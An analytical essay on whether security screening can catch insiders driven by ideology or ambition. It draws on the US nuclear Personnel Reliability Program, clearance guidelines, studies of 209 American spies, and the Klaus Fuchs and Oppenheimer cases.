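# Can reliability screening detect insiders who act from conviction or ambition?

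## What reliability screening looks for and whom it may miss

Organisations use reliability screening, before and during employment, to decide whether they can trust people with dangerous materials, weapons or systems. It is a defence against insiders, who can use their authorised access to harm the organisation or others. Locks and guards do little against insiders, who have keys and a reason to be in the building. Screening therefore examines the person, mainly for problems with drink, drugs, debt, mental illness and dishonesty. These problems are fairly common, they can make people careless or open to blackmail, and they tend to leave records.

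It is much less clear what screening does about a sober, solvent and capable employee who betrays the organisation for a cause, or who wants power and has a job that would let them take it. This matters to companies that build the most capable AI systems, because an insider might try to use such a system to seize power. Governments have dealt with the problem for longer, and the American rules for nuclear weapons staff show in detail what careful screening involves.

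### The Personnel Reliability Program

The US military runs its Personnel Reliability Program for people who work with nuclear weapons, their command and control systems, or special nuclear material (plutonium and certain forms of uranium). The Department of Defense's instruction *DoD Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Assurance* (2016) sets the standards, and its companion manual, *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015, amended May 2022), sets the procedure. The instruction is still in force. *DoW Issuances*, the directives index of the department, now called the Department of War, has entries up to late August 2026 and lists no change to the instruction since October 2019.

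The 2016 text of the instruction counts people as reliable if they are honest, stable, worthy of trust and good at their work, and if their loyalty to the United States is "unquestioned". Anyone who serves in the programme must:

- be dependable, alert and technically proficient in the job
- adapt to changes in the working environment, emergencies included
- be emotionally stable and socially well adjusted, with integrity, sound judgement and allegiance to the United States
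- have a positive attitude toward nuclear weapons duty.

A certifying official, who must have enough personal contact with the staff to judge them, decides whether each candidate qualifies. The official first confirms the candidate's security clearance, which is a government's formal decision that a person may see classified information. "Critical" posts, such as missile crew, require a Top Secret clearance, while "controlled" posts, such as guards and crane operators, require a Secret one. Medical staff review the candidate's health records, and the official reads the personnel file and interviews the candidate in person. The candidate must also take drug tests and show technical promise. Staff in some command-and-control posts also face random polygraph examinations.

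The official weighs findings against nine suitability factors: personal conduct, mental and personality disorders, finances, criminal conduct, drug misuse, alcohol, sexual harassment and assault, security violations, and misuse of computer systems. Some findings disqualify a person outright, including drug dealing, a severe substance use disorder, failed treatment for alcoholism, any past use of a drug that can cause flashbacks, and loss of the security clearance. The official's loss of confidence in the person is also enough. This lets a commander remove someone on a judgement that no rule spells out, but the commander must first notice a reason for concern.

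Evaluation continues after certification. The manual requires the certifying official to observe each person's behaviour and performance frequently and to consider what colleagues report. Certified staff must report anything about themselves or one another that may affect reliability. They also agree to let officials see their medical, police, employment and credit records, and they undergo a new background investigation every five years. If a doubt arises, the official can suspend someone for up to three months, renewable up to a year, or begin decertification, which a more senior reviewing official must approve.

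Screening runs down the chain of command. Commanders watch subordinates, and the reviewing official screens the certifying official, but the reviewing official need not hold a post in the programme unless other duties require it. This matters little when the concern is a sergeant who drinks, but more when it is a commander pursuing his own aims, because he controls the certification of the people who see him most.

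### How the rules cover allegiance

None of the nine suitability factors concerns loyalty. ClearanceJobs (2025), a news site for people who hold clearances, notes that the manual's list resembles the one used for clearances but leaves out allegiance, foreign influence and foreign preference. Allegiance is still one of the programme's qualifying criteria, and the clearance process, which every member must pass, examines all three.

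That process follows the Security Executive Agent's *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017), usually known as SEAD 4. It consists of thirteen guidelines, lettered A to M, and an adjudicator (the official who decides on the clearance) considers them together. Guideline A, on allegiance, contains an unusual admission: "There is no positive test for allegiance, but there are negative indicators." The adjudicator may count against an applicant:

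- involvement in, support for, training for or advocacy of sabotage, espionage, treason, terrorism or sedition against the United States
- association or sympathy with people who commit or attempt such acts
- association or sympathy with people or organisations that use or advocate force, or other illegal means, to overthrow or influence a government in the United States, to obstruct officials, to take revenge for perceived wrongs by government, or to deprive others of their rights.

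Most of the evidence Guideline A lists concerns acts and associations. It does not list political or moral opinions, so an applicant can think American foreign policy wicked or nuclear weapons immoral without raising a concern under it. Advocacy and sympathy do count, however, when they involve espionage, violence or illegal methods. An applicant can also resolve concerns about an old association, for instance by showing that it was brief and due to curiosity or academic interest.

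There are good reasons to draw the line there. If adjudicators treated dissent as disloyalty, they would flag a great many harmless people (false positives). But the choice means that adjudicators need evidence from something the applicant has said, joined, signed or done. An applicant who has kept a dangerous conviction private gives them none. SEAD 4 acknowledges that the process depends on applicants providing relevant information about their background and character.

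Adjudicators have more evidence to draw on under Guidelines B and C, because registries and border officials keep records of much of what these guidelines cover. Under B, foreign influence, an adjudicator looks at relatives, contacts, property and business interests abroad that might divide a person's loyalties or expose them to pressure. Under C, foreign preference, the adjudicator looks for signs that someone puts another country first, such as a foreign passport they failed to disclose or a post in a foreign government. These guidelines are of little use against someone whose cause is domestic or purely moral, or who wants power for himself. A domestic plot against the government falls under Guideline A, but an adjudicator can apply it only after someone has found the association, the sympathy or the act.

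SEAD 4 also does not apply to the President, the Vice President, members of Congress, Supreme Court justices or federal judges.

In practice, Guideline A seldom decides a case. ClearanceJobs (2017) looked at the published decisions of the Defense Department's hearings office and found none that rested on it, but many that rested on foreign influence or foreign preference. The consultancy EASI Consult (2009) reviewed the 2005 guidelines, whose wording on allegiance was much the same, and reported on a sample of 1,084 background investigations, none of which raised a significant allegiance issue. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence released that review in 2016.

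Those zeros do not prove that the guideline fails to detect spies, because the base rate, meaning the share of the screened group who really are dangerous, is very low. If one applicant in 10,000 were a spy, a sample of 1,084 would contain no spy about nine times in ten, and even a perfect test would then find none. Guideline A may also deter people from applying. The lack of supporting research counts more against the guideline. EASI Consult searched for studies of whether allegiance evidence predicts later security violations and found none. Studies of caught spies did not answer the question because they had no comparison group of similar people who had stayed loyal. The reviewers still thought it plausible that spies show more allegiance problems than others do, but nobody had measured how many spies showed them when they received their clearances, which is the figure that matters for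 screening.

### Conviction, ambition and the moment the danger begins

The hardest person to screen for is the high-functioning insider, who performs well, has a stable life and shows none of the usual warning signs. Ideology or ambition could drive such a person. An ideological insider acts for a cause, a country or a moral belief more than for money. An ambitious insider uses the authority of his post to take power for himself or a small group. The two motives can mix, as when an officer sincerely believes that the country needs him in charge.

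Someone who acts from conviction needs access to a secret, a weapon or a person, which even a junior post may provide. Someone who wants power usually needs other people to obey, or a system that will do the work in their place, so seniority matters much more. People also have reason to hide a conviction their employer would object to, whereas they often don't need to hide ambition, because organisations expect it of those they promote.

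When an insider becomes a threat matters as much as the motive. Some already intend to betray the organisation when they apply. The first background investigation is the best chance of catching them, provided their intent has left traces such as contacts or travel.

Others change after joining, so even a thorough initial investigation would rightly pass them. Detecting them then depends on colleagues, supervisors and later investigations. EASI Consult's review drew on the theory of planned behaviour, a general psychological account of how attitudes and intentions lead to action. According to that theory, past behaviour predicts future behaviour well only while circumstances and motives stay the same. Once beliefs change, a person's present intention becomes the better predictor. This helps to explain why an old file is a poor guide to people who have changed, since reliability checks mostly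 gather information about the past.

Some insiders hardly change at all but are promoted to a post where an ambition they have always had becomes dangerous. A captain who dreams of running the country becomes a threat to the state once promoted to general and given command of the troops around the capital. The Personnel Reliability Program requires a new interview when a member moves to another post in the program. If the reviewing official stays the same, however, nobody has to go through the medical and personnel records again, and those records would show the same person as before anyway.

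### The critical-path model

The best-known reason for optimism about screening is a theory that insiders give themselves away. Shaw and Sellers's *Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks* (in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, June 2015) draws on case histories and earlier studies to describe betrayal as the end of a path with four elements, which tend to build up in a rough order.

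It begins with personal predispositions: a medical or psychiatric condition that affects judgement, a difficult personality, a history of breaking rules, risky social ties, or unusual travel. In one cited study of 24 convicted American spies, 20 had difficulties with alcohol. Few people with such characteristics ever harm their employer.

Personal, professional or financial stressors, such as a death in the family, a bad performance review or a debt, then act on the predisposition. In another study, 78 per cent of insiders had experienced at least one negative event at work before they contacted a foreign government, and 92 per cent had experienced one before they handed over information.

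Under this pressure the person starts to behave in ways that worry others, such as arguing with colleagues, missing work, breaking security rules or travelling abroad without reporting it. Shaw and Sellers report that 80 per cent of the offenders in one study had come to their organisation's attention through such conduct before they acted.

The last element is how the organisation responds. It may ignore the behaviour, investigate it badly, or humiliate and dismiss the employee. A clumsy response can push someone further along the path, while a good one can take them off it.

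Benedict Arnold, the American general who went over to the British in 1780, is one of the worked examples. He had a record of fights, arrests and smuggling, and he had friends among British officials. He then suffered war injuries, lawsuits, money troubles and professional setbacks. He wrote a petulant letter to Congress, insulted the members of his court martial and turned down a command that George Washington offered him. Washington apparently did not realize how disaffected Arnold was, and did not worry about his odd questions about American spies working against the British.

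The model predicts visible signs at every stage. Predispositions leave a history, and stress produces resentment that shows at work. Preparation can also give an insider away. One study of attacks on financial firms' computer systems found that in 31 per cent of them, someone else, most often a co-worker, had specific information about the insider's plans or activities. *Assessing the Mind of the Malicious Insider*, a paper on insider-threat monitoring, rests on a similar assumption, that a loyal employee does not turn suddenly and that lesser misconduct commonly comes first. If this is right, good supervisors who talk to one another should catch most insiders in time.

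Shaw and Sellers go further and write that "Normal and well-adjusted people do not commit hostile insider acts." The evidence for this important claim is weaker than its wording suggests. The cases come from insiders who were caught, and people who show few signs are presumably harder to catch, so the sample overrepresents those with obvious signs. Most employees also have a bad review or a quarrel with a colleague at some point in their careers, so nobody can tell how much a figure of 92 per cent means without knowing the rate among loyal staff. Hindsight is another problem, because an investigator who searches a traitor's whole life for any of a long list of troubles will almost always find one.

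Even if the figures are right and 80 per cent of offenders had come to notice, 20 per cent had not, and some of those may have been high-functioning insiders. Such a person may be under no more stress than anyone else and may not resent colleagues or superiors. Conviction can motivate someone who has no grievance at work, and an ambitious person whose career is going well has little to be disgruntled about.

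The model's developers have not claimed that it can pick out future traitors. In 2015 they wrote that the science was in its infancy and that its power to predict who would act was not well established. The model now also covers, to some extent, insiders who act from belief. *From Research to Practice and Back Again* (Shaw, 2024) describes an added stressor, a clash of norms between employee and employer, such as anger over public health rules at work during the pandemic. This helps when the employee lets the clash show.

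### Where screening can fail

A dangerous person who passes the screening is a false negative. Such failures have different causes, and a remedy for one may have no effect on another.

The rules may have no criterion for the trait. Ambition, the clearest example, is not among the programme's nine suitability factors or the concerns in SEAD 4. The closest match in SEAD 4 is a mention of manipulative and exploitative behaviour under psychological conditions. An organisation could add a criterion for ambition, but it would also flag a large share of the organisation's best candidates for promotion.

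Screening has a criterion for allegiance, but a disloyal person may leave no sign for anyone to find. More forms and interviews of the same kind will not help much, so the organisation needs either a test that detects intent directly, if one exists, or a limit on what one person can do. The usual limit is the two-person rule, which requires two authorised people to act together before a sensitive step can go ahead. The Personnel Reliability Program uses this rule as well as screening. Its manual forbids a two-person team in which both members have only interim certification, so at least one must have been through the full process.

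Finally, people may see a warning sign and fail to act on it effectively. Shaw and Sellers's fullest example is Chelsea Manning, the US Army soldier who passed a huge number of classified files to WikiLeaks in 2010. A supervisor had recommended discharge, and the Army had received psychological advice against sending Manning to a war zone. After a violent episode and a demotion, the Army took away Manning's weapon but not Manning's access to classified systems. Shaw and Sellers list ordinary reasons for inaction: privacy rules, offices that do not share information, fear of ruining a colleague's career, fear of retribution, and a belief that management favours the person in question. That last belief probably protects high performers most.

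Telling these failures apart in a real case takes some discipline, because after the event almost any detail can look like a warning. A sign is useful for screening only if someone could have seen it at the time, and if it was not just as common among harmless colleagues. The same questions therefore apply to a spy, a saboteur, an assassin or a general who plans a coup:

- What did the organisation check, both at entry and later?
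- What could other people see before the harm occurred?
- Who noticed, and what did they do about it?
- What stopped the insider, or limited the damage?

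## What the records of 209 American spies show

The Defense Personnel and Security Research Center keeps a database of Americans who spied on their own country. The Pentagon set up the center in 1986, after the arrest of John Walker, a Navy radioman who had sold secrets for about 20 years. *Americans Who Spied Against Their Country Since World War II* (Wood and Wiskoff, 1992) was the first published analysis of the database and covered 117 people. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) is the fourth and covers 209.

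Courts convicted most of the 209 of espionage, attempted espionage or a related crime. Herbig also counted people who defected, died or received immunity before a trial, if there was clear evidence against them. Besides classic spies, who passed defence secrets to a foreign government, the group includes people who leaked to the press, as Edward Snowden did, broke export laws or stole trade secrets. The data came mainly from newspapers, biographies and other open sources. Herbig sorted people by when they began: 68 between 1947 and 1979, 74 in the 1980s and 67 from 1990 onwards.

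### Money, loyalty and ego

The coders worked with seven motives. They recorded a person's only motive as the sole motive and ranked multiple motives as primary, secondary and tertiary. The ranking was needed for cases like that of Tai Shen Kuo, a New Orleans businessman who gathered American secrets for China. Herbig finds ingratiation, recognition, divided loyalties and thrills in his case, but treats money as primary. The table gives each person's main motive, meaning the sole or primary one.

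| Main motive | Began 1947–1979 | Began 1980–1989 | Began 1990–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 44% | 63% | 37% |
| Divided loyalties | 22% | 18% | 35% |
| Disgruntlement | 17% | 7% | 15% |
| Ingratiation | 7% | 9% | 10% |
| Coercion | 7% | 0% | 0% |
| Thrills | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| Recognition or ego | 0% | 1% | 1% |

"Divided loyalties" is the category closest to conviction. Herbig defines it as a commitment to another country or cause that the person puts before the United States. It covers communists, supporters of al-Qaeda and people who want to help the country where their parents were born. In the most recent group, it was the main motive almost as often as money.

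To explain that rise, Herbig suggests that travel and the internet help people keep up foreign ties, and that more people with such ties now hold sensitive jobs. But part of the rise may reflect who is in the database, since she also points out that the later cases include more kinds of offence, such as acting as an unregistered foreign agent.

The numbers are also so small that a few cases can change the percentages substantially. An earlier edition, *Changes in Espionage by Americans* (Herbig, 2008), included only 37 people who began spying after 1990. Among those with a sole motive, 57 per cent had acted from divided loyalties and 7 per cent, a single person, for money. By 2017 the group had grown to 67. Of the 22 with a sole motive, nine had acted from divided loyalties and seven for money. These figures better support the conclusion that conviction has become a common motive than the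 conclusion that it has overtaken greed.

Payment is a poor guide to motive, because many spies went unpaid for reasons other than idealism. In the most recent group, 34 of the 50 people whose payment is known (68 per cent) received nothing. Across all three periods, 94 people went unpaid. The authorities stopped 46 of them before they could hand anything over, and only 24 went unpaid because they sought no money and acted from ideology or loyalty to another country or cause.

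Recognition or ego made up 2 per cent of all the motives recorded for the earliest group and 13 per cent for the latest. In the latest group, 18 of the 67 offenders wanted recognition to some degree, but it was the main motive for only one. Ego seems to be an additional motive for spying more often than the sole one.

None of the seven categories is a wish for power. In 2008 Herbig noted that several of the newest offenders had hoped to advance their careers, but that is very different from wanting to rule. Spying is also an odd crime for someone who wants power, since it usually gives the advantage to somebody else. The database is therefore much better evidence about insiders who act from conviction than about those who want power.

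### What was visible beforehand

In an appendix to the 2017 study, Herbig counts personal troubles in the six months before each person began to spy, along with some signs that appeared later. Debt was the most common trouble, reportedly affecting 68 of the 209 people (33 per cent). Other people had described 17 per cent as greedy and 11 per cent as financially irresponsible. Marital problems appear in 10 per cent of cases and a recent separation or divorce in 9 per cent.

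Marked changes in behaviour were rarer. Seven people, or 3 per cent, showed them only before they started spying, and another nine showed them both before and during it. Unexplained wealth was more common, at 21 per cent, but it appeared only after the spying had begun.

On these figures, a screen that flagged everyone with debt trouble would have a sensitivity (the share of dangerous people a test flags) of about one third. A supervisor who waited for a striking change in someone's behaviour would have had warning in 16 of the 209 cases.

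Screening probably works less well on insiders who act from conviction. Money was the main motive for 102 of the 209 spies and divided loyalties for 52. Herbig does not break down the warning signs by motive, but debt is presumably more common among people who sell secrets than among people who give them away. If so, a debt check would find fewer than a third of those who give secrets away.

Some of the vices that reliability programmes look for have almost disappeared among known spies. In Herbig's 2008 study, 41 per cent of those who began in the 1980s had misused drugs, compared with one out of 37 after 1990. Alcohol abuse fell from 30 per cent in the earliest group to 8 per cent in the latest, and gambling addiction fell to zero. Only debt held steady, at about a third in every period. Screening may account for some of the decline by keeping out heavy drinkers and drug users. Age also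 matters, because many of the spies of the 1980s were young, low-ranking servicemen, whereas half of those in the 2017 data who began after 1990 were 40 or older.

Foreign ties became more common over the same years. After 1990, 58 per cent of the offenders in the 2008 study had relatives or close friends abroad. The clearance guidelines on foreign influence and foreign preference cover such ties, so screening can often pick up signs of a spy's divided loyalties. Foreign ties alone do not identify a spy, however, because a great many loyal Americans also have family abroad.

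Checking for a wider range of concerns flags more spies. Herbig and Wiskoff (2002), in *Espionage Against the United States by American Citizens 1947-2001*, the second study in the series, checked 150 spies against the full list of official security concerns and found at least one concern in 80 per cent of them. This figure is the series' strongest support for screening, but Herbig and Wiskoff warn against relying on it because the same concerns are so common among cleared staff, and spying is so rare, that the concerns cannot predict espionage by themselves.

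As a made-up example, suppose that ten of an agency's 100,000 cleared employees are spies, and that a third of the spies and a tenth of everyone else have debt trouble. Flagging everyone in debt trouble would identify about three spies and miss the other seven, while also flagging about 10,000 loyal employees. A list of concerns broad enough to catch eight of the ten spies would flag many more loyal employees. Investigators could use such a list to decide whom to look at more closely, but an employer could not sensibly dismiss people based on it.

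Herbig and Wiskoff conclude that very few people apply for a clearance already intending to spy, and recommend putting more effort into reassessing experienced staff. But at least six of the 150 were screened while they were spying and kept their clearances. James Fondren, a retired Air Force officer, began writing paid papers for Kuo's Chinese contact in the late 1990s. In 2001 he took a Pentagon post and regained his Top Secret clearance, and he kept writing the papers until 2008.

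### Which way the flaws in the data push

Like the figures behind the critical-path model, these cover only people who were caught or at least came to official notice. This selection bias probably exaggerates the warning signs here too. Surveillance and tips account for about three-fifths of the known methods of detection in each period, and both are more likely to expose someone who behaves oddly or talks too much.

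The bias may distort the motives too. Someone who wants to sell secrets has to find a buyer, and the buyer is sometimes an undercover FBI agent. A quarter of the 150 spies in the 2002 study never passed anything on, and three-quarters of those failures came in the 1980s, when money was most common as a motive. Clumsy sellers are therefore likely to be overrepresented compared with careful spies who act from conviction. The database also leaves out cases that remain classified, and people whom the government identified but chose not to expose.

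Missing information has the opposite effect, because Herbig calculates the warning signs as shares of all 209 people. Someone whose marriage no journalist described counts the same as someone happily married. She acknowledges that much of this information is missing. Several signs are on record only because another person reported them, and people are often reluctant to do that. In a 1994 national poll, half of respondents said they would immediately report a colleague who broke security rules, and half said they would first try to persuade the colleague to stop. The true share of these spies who had debts, or whose behaviour changed, must therefore be higher than the figures suggest, though nobody can tell by how much.

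Coders judged the spies' motives, often from what the spies said about themselves after their arrest. Herbig observes that by then spies tend to see their past intentions generously. This would overstate principled motives and understate money and ego. That is a reason to doubt that conviction has become quite as common a motive as money, even if selection bias has the opposite effect.

Like the critical-path studies, the database has no comparison with honest staff, which makes its percentages look more informative than they are. Selection bias and missing entries may partly cancel out, but no one knows which is larger. The case against using these signs to predict who will spy holds either way, because even a sensitivity of 80 per cent would leave a security office with a vast number of false positives.

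### Worrying behaviour among spies and saboteurs

Band, Cappelli and colleagues (2006) found a more encouraging result in *Comparing Insider IT Sabotage and Espionage*, a study of nine spies and 30 people who had sabotaged their employers' computer systems. All nine spies and 27 of the saboteurs had shown worrying behaviour before or during the crime, such as absences, arguments, poor work or breaches of security rules.

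Aldrich Ames, the CIA officer who betrayed the agency's Soviet sources, is the clearest example. He drank heavily throughout his career and left secret communications equipment unsecured. He once got so drunk at a softball game that he had to be driven home, and he left his badge and cryptic notes on the field. His superiors knew about much of this and did little about it.

The studies counted different things, which helps explain why this finding differs so much from Herbig's 3 per cent. Herbig counted only people who broke sharply from their normal conduct before the spying and did not do so afterwards, so someone who had always drunk too much would not qualify on that basis. Band and colleagues counted a much broader range of conduct, both before and during the crime. They also chose sabotage cases whose files held enough detail, and more detailed files are likely to contain more signs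 of trouble. Their nine spies were a special group too, chosen because they had used computers in their spying.

Some of the coding is also questionable. One appendix lists Ana Montes, a Cuban agent with an excellent record, as having personal traits that made her a risk, but another sorts such traits into four types and lists her under none of them. Band and colleagues write that six of the nine spies were under stress and name Montes, Leandro Aragoncillo and a man called Hoffman as the exceptions, but their table records stress for Aragoncillo and Hoffman and marks two other spies as unknown. With only nine cases, these inconsistencies matter. The study also isn't independent support for the critical-path model, because Eric Shaw, who developed the model, co-wrote the study.

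The saboteurs may be a poor guide to insiders who act from conviction, because most saboteurs were angry with their employer and many attacked after losing their jobs. A contented employee with a cause has no such history. Band and colleagues warn that screening for personal traits would produce many false positives, and they call for tests on the records of ordinary staff. They cite research showing that employees fairly commonly feel wronged by a supervisor, and that those who do often want revenge.

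The findings on computer use are more promising. All eight spy cases with enough information contained evidence of improper access to classified material that an audit could have found. Aragoncillo, who passed American documents to politicians in the Philippines, searched an FBI system for at least seven months for Philippine material that he did not need for his job. He printed or downloaded 101 classified documents. The system logged his searches, but nobody reviewed the logs until he tried to help an accomplice whom immigration officers had arrested. Because an audit does not depend on signs of debt, drinking or temperament, it could expose a stable employee who acts from conviction. It is much less likely to work when that employee wants secrets they already handle every day.

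## Klaus Fuchs, Robert Oppenheimer and political screening in the atomic bomb project

An audit would probably not have caught Klaus Fuchs, because he gave away the secrets he worked on. Fuchs was a German physicist who joined Britain's atomic bomb project in 1941, went with it to the United States and passed its results to the Soviet Union. He spied because he was a communist. British officials had held a report since 1934 that he was a communist, but they cleared him anyway.

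Robert Oppenheimer directed Los Alamos, the American laboratory that designed the bomb. He lost his clearance in 1954 over his communist associations and supposed defects of character, although the board that heard his case thought him loyal. The bomb project came closer than most organisations to screening people for belief, and its history includes a false negative, Klaus Fuchs, and what looks like a false positive, Oppenheimer.

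### What British officials knew about Fuchs

Fuchs was the son of a Lutheran pastor with left-wing views. As a student he joined the Social Democrats, then left them for the Communist Party because he thought their opposition to the Nazis was too weak. He fled to Britain in 1933, studied physics at Bristol and later worked in Edinburgh under Max Born, a fellow refugee.

In 1934 the German consul in Bristol told the local chief constable that Klaus Fuchs had been a communist, according to files of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, described in *How atom spy slipped security net* (Reynolds, 2003). The German police had supplied the details, including that Fuchs had made election campaign speeches for the party. Frank Close, one of Fuchs's biographers, said in a lecture that this report is the first item in 25 volumes of MI5 files. According to Close (2020), officials disregarded it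 every time they vetted Fuchs because it came from the Gestapo.

British officials had some reason to distrust the Gestapo's report on Fuchs. Clement Attlee, the prime minister when Fuchs went to prison, told Parliament that the Gestapo had accused everybody of being a communist. He also said that officials had looked into the report and found no support for it, but Reynolds found no sign in the files that anyone had examined it.

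Officials might have confirmed the report by asking people who knew Fuchs. Reviewing Norman Moss's biography *Klaus Fuchs* in the London Review of Books, the scientist Max Perutz quotes Born as writing that Fuchs never hid his communism. A physicist also told Perutz that he and Fuchs had belonged to the same communist cell in Bristol. Moss replied that none of Fuchs's close friends knew he had been an active communist in Germany. All these recollections date from after Fuchs's arrest, when people had reasons to claim they had known all along or had known nothing.

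### Four clearances

In 1941 Rudolf Peierls, a refugee physicist who had helped start the bomb project, wanted Fuchs as his assistant in Birmingham. According to Peierls's account, quoted in Spartacus Educational's *Klaus Fuchs*, officials at first told him not to reveal to Fuchs what the work was for. Peierls answered that Fuchs would be useless to him without knowing exactly what the project was trying to do, and in the end they cleared Fuchs. Peierls's condition ruled out the usual compromise of employing a doubtful person but limiting what he learns.

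MI5 asked Birmingham's chief constable whether Fuchs had attracted attention through his politics. The chief constable answered that Fuchs had not, that Peierls vouched for him, and that Fuchs said he took only a "passive" interest in politics. The need for scientists also mattered. Coldspur's *The Mysterious Affair at Peierls (Part 2)*, an independent researcher's study that is hostile to Peierls, reports that the Ministry of Aircraft Production had no qualms about recruiting a communist and that the checks dragged on for months after Fuchs had started work.

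Fuchs needed clearance again in 1943, to go to America. Daphne Bosanquet, an MI5 officer, had an informant's report that he took part in the usual communist propaganda but was never prominent. She thought it was safe to leave him in his job because he had apparently caused no trouble there. She also thought he was unlikely to be in close touch with anyone of interest. Reynolds writes that she based this second judgement on a two-week check of his mail. By then Fuchs had been in contact with Soviet officials for more than a year.

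Her colleague A. d'Arcy Hughes objected that a man whom others had described as clever and dangerous should perhaps not have access to the most secret information. He argued that such a man would cause no trouble but might well pass information on. MI5 cleared Fuchs anyway. Another officer, Major Garrett, thought Fuchs would be "rather safer in America", where he would find it hard to meet communists.

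In 1944 Fuchs moved to Los Alamos. Garrett wrote that it would not be desirable to mention Fuchs's "proclivities" to the American authorities, and the Americans did not ask. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951), a report for the US Congress, explains that the army accepted Britain's written assurance about Fuchs without inquiry because Britain was a sovereign ally. The agreement between the two countries did not set out how either should vet its staff. The army was also trying to keep out German, Italian and Japanese agents, and it did not let the FBI investigate project staff. J. Edgar Hoover said in 1950 that nobody had told the FBI that a British atomic mission was in the country, according to the New Zealand newspaper archive Papers Past. American officials were therefore relying on checks they had not seen, which depended heavily on Peierls's good opinion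 and Fuchs's quiet behaviour.

The fourth clearance came in 1946, when Fuchs returned to lead theoretical physics at Harwell, Britain's new atomic research centre. Michael Serpell of MI5 warned that Fuchs's political quietness did not reduce the danger, but Roger Hollis, a future head of the service, saw no sign of espionage. Henry Arnold, Harwell's security officer, also had doubts about Fuchs, and MI5 watched him for several months from January 1947. The surveillance found nothing because Fuchs had temporarily broken off contact with the Soviets, according to *‘What did you do to them Klaus?’* (Kassimeris and Price, 2023), a history based largely on MI5 files.

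Each time, officials mainly wanted to know whether Fuchs was politically active in Britain. Political activity might have exposed an agitator, but a spy has good reason to avoid it, so Fuchs's caution made him look safer.

### What he passed on and how codebreakers found him

Fuchs gave the Soviet Union information on both main parts of building an atomic bomb, making the explosive material and designing the weapon. In New York he worked on gaseous diffusion, a way of separating out the rare form of uranium used in bombs, and learned the design of the plant that used it. At Los Alamos he worked on the plutonium bomb. Perutz lists what Fuchs said he handed over at one meeting, including the size of the explosive casing, the amount of plutonium required and much of what was known about implosion, which sets off the bomb by crushing its core. Fuchs once drove out of Los Alamos with a scale drawing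 of the bomb in his car.

Oppenheimer and General Leslie Groves, who commanded the American project, each thought Fuchs might have saved the Soviets about a year. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy estimated that Fuchs and three others together saved them at least 18 months. Perutz doubted all such estimates, because nobody can know how long Soviet scientists would have taken to solve the same problems alone.

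Almost nothing in Fuchs's conduct at work would have worried a supervisor, and by the standards of most reliability programmes he was a high-functioning insider. Hans Bethe, his superior at Los Alamos, called him one of the most valuable people in the division and said that everybody liked him. He was known for following security rules scrupulously, and on a committee that decided which atomic information to release, he always voted for secrecy. He took small sums from the Soviets, but the Joint Committee did not think money was an important inducement. Some acquaintances found him strange. The physicist Edward Teller thought him pathologically taciturn, and Peierls's wife Genia said that he drank like a fish. But plenty of loyal physicists were shy, and his drinking did not harm his work.

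Fuchs was exposed through codebreaking rather than vetting. The Venona programme, an American and later joint Anglo-American effort to decode intercepted Soviet messages, found wartime cables about a source called "Rest" and later "Charles". In August 1949 the cables pointed investigators to one of two British scientists who had worked in New York, Fuchs or Peierls. Accounts differ on who deserves credit. The Joint Committee wrote of an American lead, whereas Close argues that GCHQ, Britain's codebreaking agency, played the key part.

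MI5 tapped both men's telephones and came to see Fuchs as the more likely suspect. But according to The National Archives, its investigation found no evidence that he had spied, and the conviction rested solely on his confession. Fuchs had given the investigators an opening by telling the authorities that his father planned to move to the Soviet zone of Germany. He first denied the accusation, then confessed to an MI5 interrogator. Police arrested him in February 1950, and on 1 March a court sentenced him to 14 years in prison.

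In his confession, Fuchs described a "controlled schizophrenia" in which he kept real friendships in one compartment of his mind and his work for the Soviets in another. He also said he had come to disapprove of many Soviet actions and had stopped going to meetings. If so, his beliefs had changed twice since his youth, but the 1934 report in his file had not changed.

Without Venona, investigators might never have identified Fuchs, and other spies escaped punishment. Theodore Hall, a young American physicist at Los Alamos, volunteered secrets to the Soviet Union out of conviction and was never prosecuted. The Independent ranks him with Fuchs among the most important atom spies and notes that his role became public only in the 1990s. He is not on the Joint Committee's 1951 list of people who had betrayed atomic secrets.

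### The case against Oppenheimer

Oppenheimer's political record was also known. In the 1930s he had supported left-wing causes, and several people close to him, including his brother and his wife, had been communists. Army security officers did not want to clear him for Los Alamos. In July 1943 Groves ordered them to clear him regardless of the information they had about him, because he considered Oppenheimer essential. British officials made much the same choice about Fuchs that year.

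After the war Oppenheimer advised the government and opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian body that had taken over the bomb programme, suspended his clearance in December 1953. A three-member board heard the case the following spring. It found that he was loyal and had been highly discreet with secrets, but recommended by two votes to one that he not get his clearance back. The majority cited his disregard for the security system, his susceptibility to influence, his conduct over the hydrogen bomb and a lack of candour in his testimony.

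In June 1954 the commission agreed by four votes to one. Its majority opinion relied on "fundamental defects" in Oppenheimer's character and on associations with communists that it considered imprudent. The best evidence against his character was that in 1943 he had lied to security officers about a friend's approach to him on behalf of the Soviets. A security officer could reasonably take that seriously, whatever Oppenheimer's politics. But the lie was eleven years old, and the commission had cleared him in 1947 with much of the same information. Los Alamos National Laboratory points out that the ruling had nothing to do with any mishandling of atomic secrets.

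In December 2022 the energy secretary, Jennifer Granholm, vacated the Atomic Energy Commission's 1954 decision on Oppenheimer. The Department of Energy's *Secretary Granholm Statement on DOE Order Vacating 1954 Atomic Energy Commission Decision* (2022) says that the process was flawed and broke the commission's own regulations. It also says that more evidence of bias had since emerged and that the evidence of Oppenheimer's loyalty had grown stronger. According to Los Alamos's summary of the order, the decision seems to have had much more to do with discrediting Oppenheimer than with security.

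Calling Oppenheimer a false positive of political screening is therefore a little too simple. The board found him loyal and discreet, the two qualities that matter most in someone who keeps secrets, and the commission removed him on the broader grounds of "character" and "associations". Those terms were loose enough for officials to use against a man whose advice they disliked. Any organisation that screens for belief takes on this risk, because the people who apply the test have political interests too.

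### Whether political screening could have worked

On one reading of the Fuchs case, officials had good evidence and overrode it. The 1934 report described specific acts and was right about his party membership. An informant later said that Fuchs still took part in communist propaganda. Hughes and Serpell saw the danger at the time, so criticism of the officials does not depend on hindsight. Kassimeris and Price write that in peacetime officials would have refused clearance to scientists with such beliefs, but that winning the war came first.

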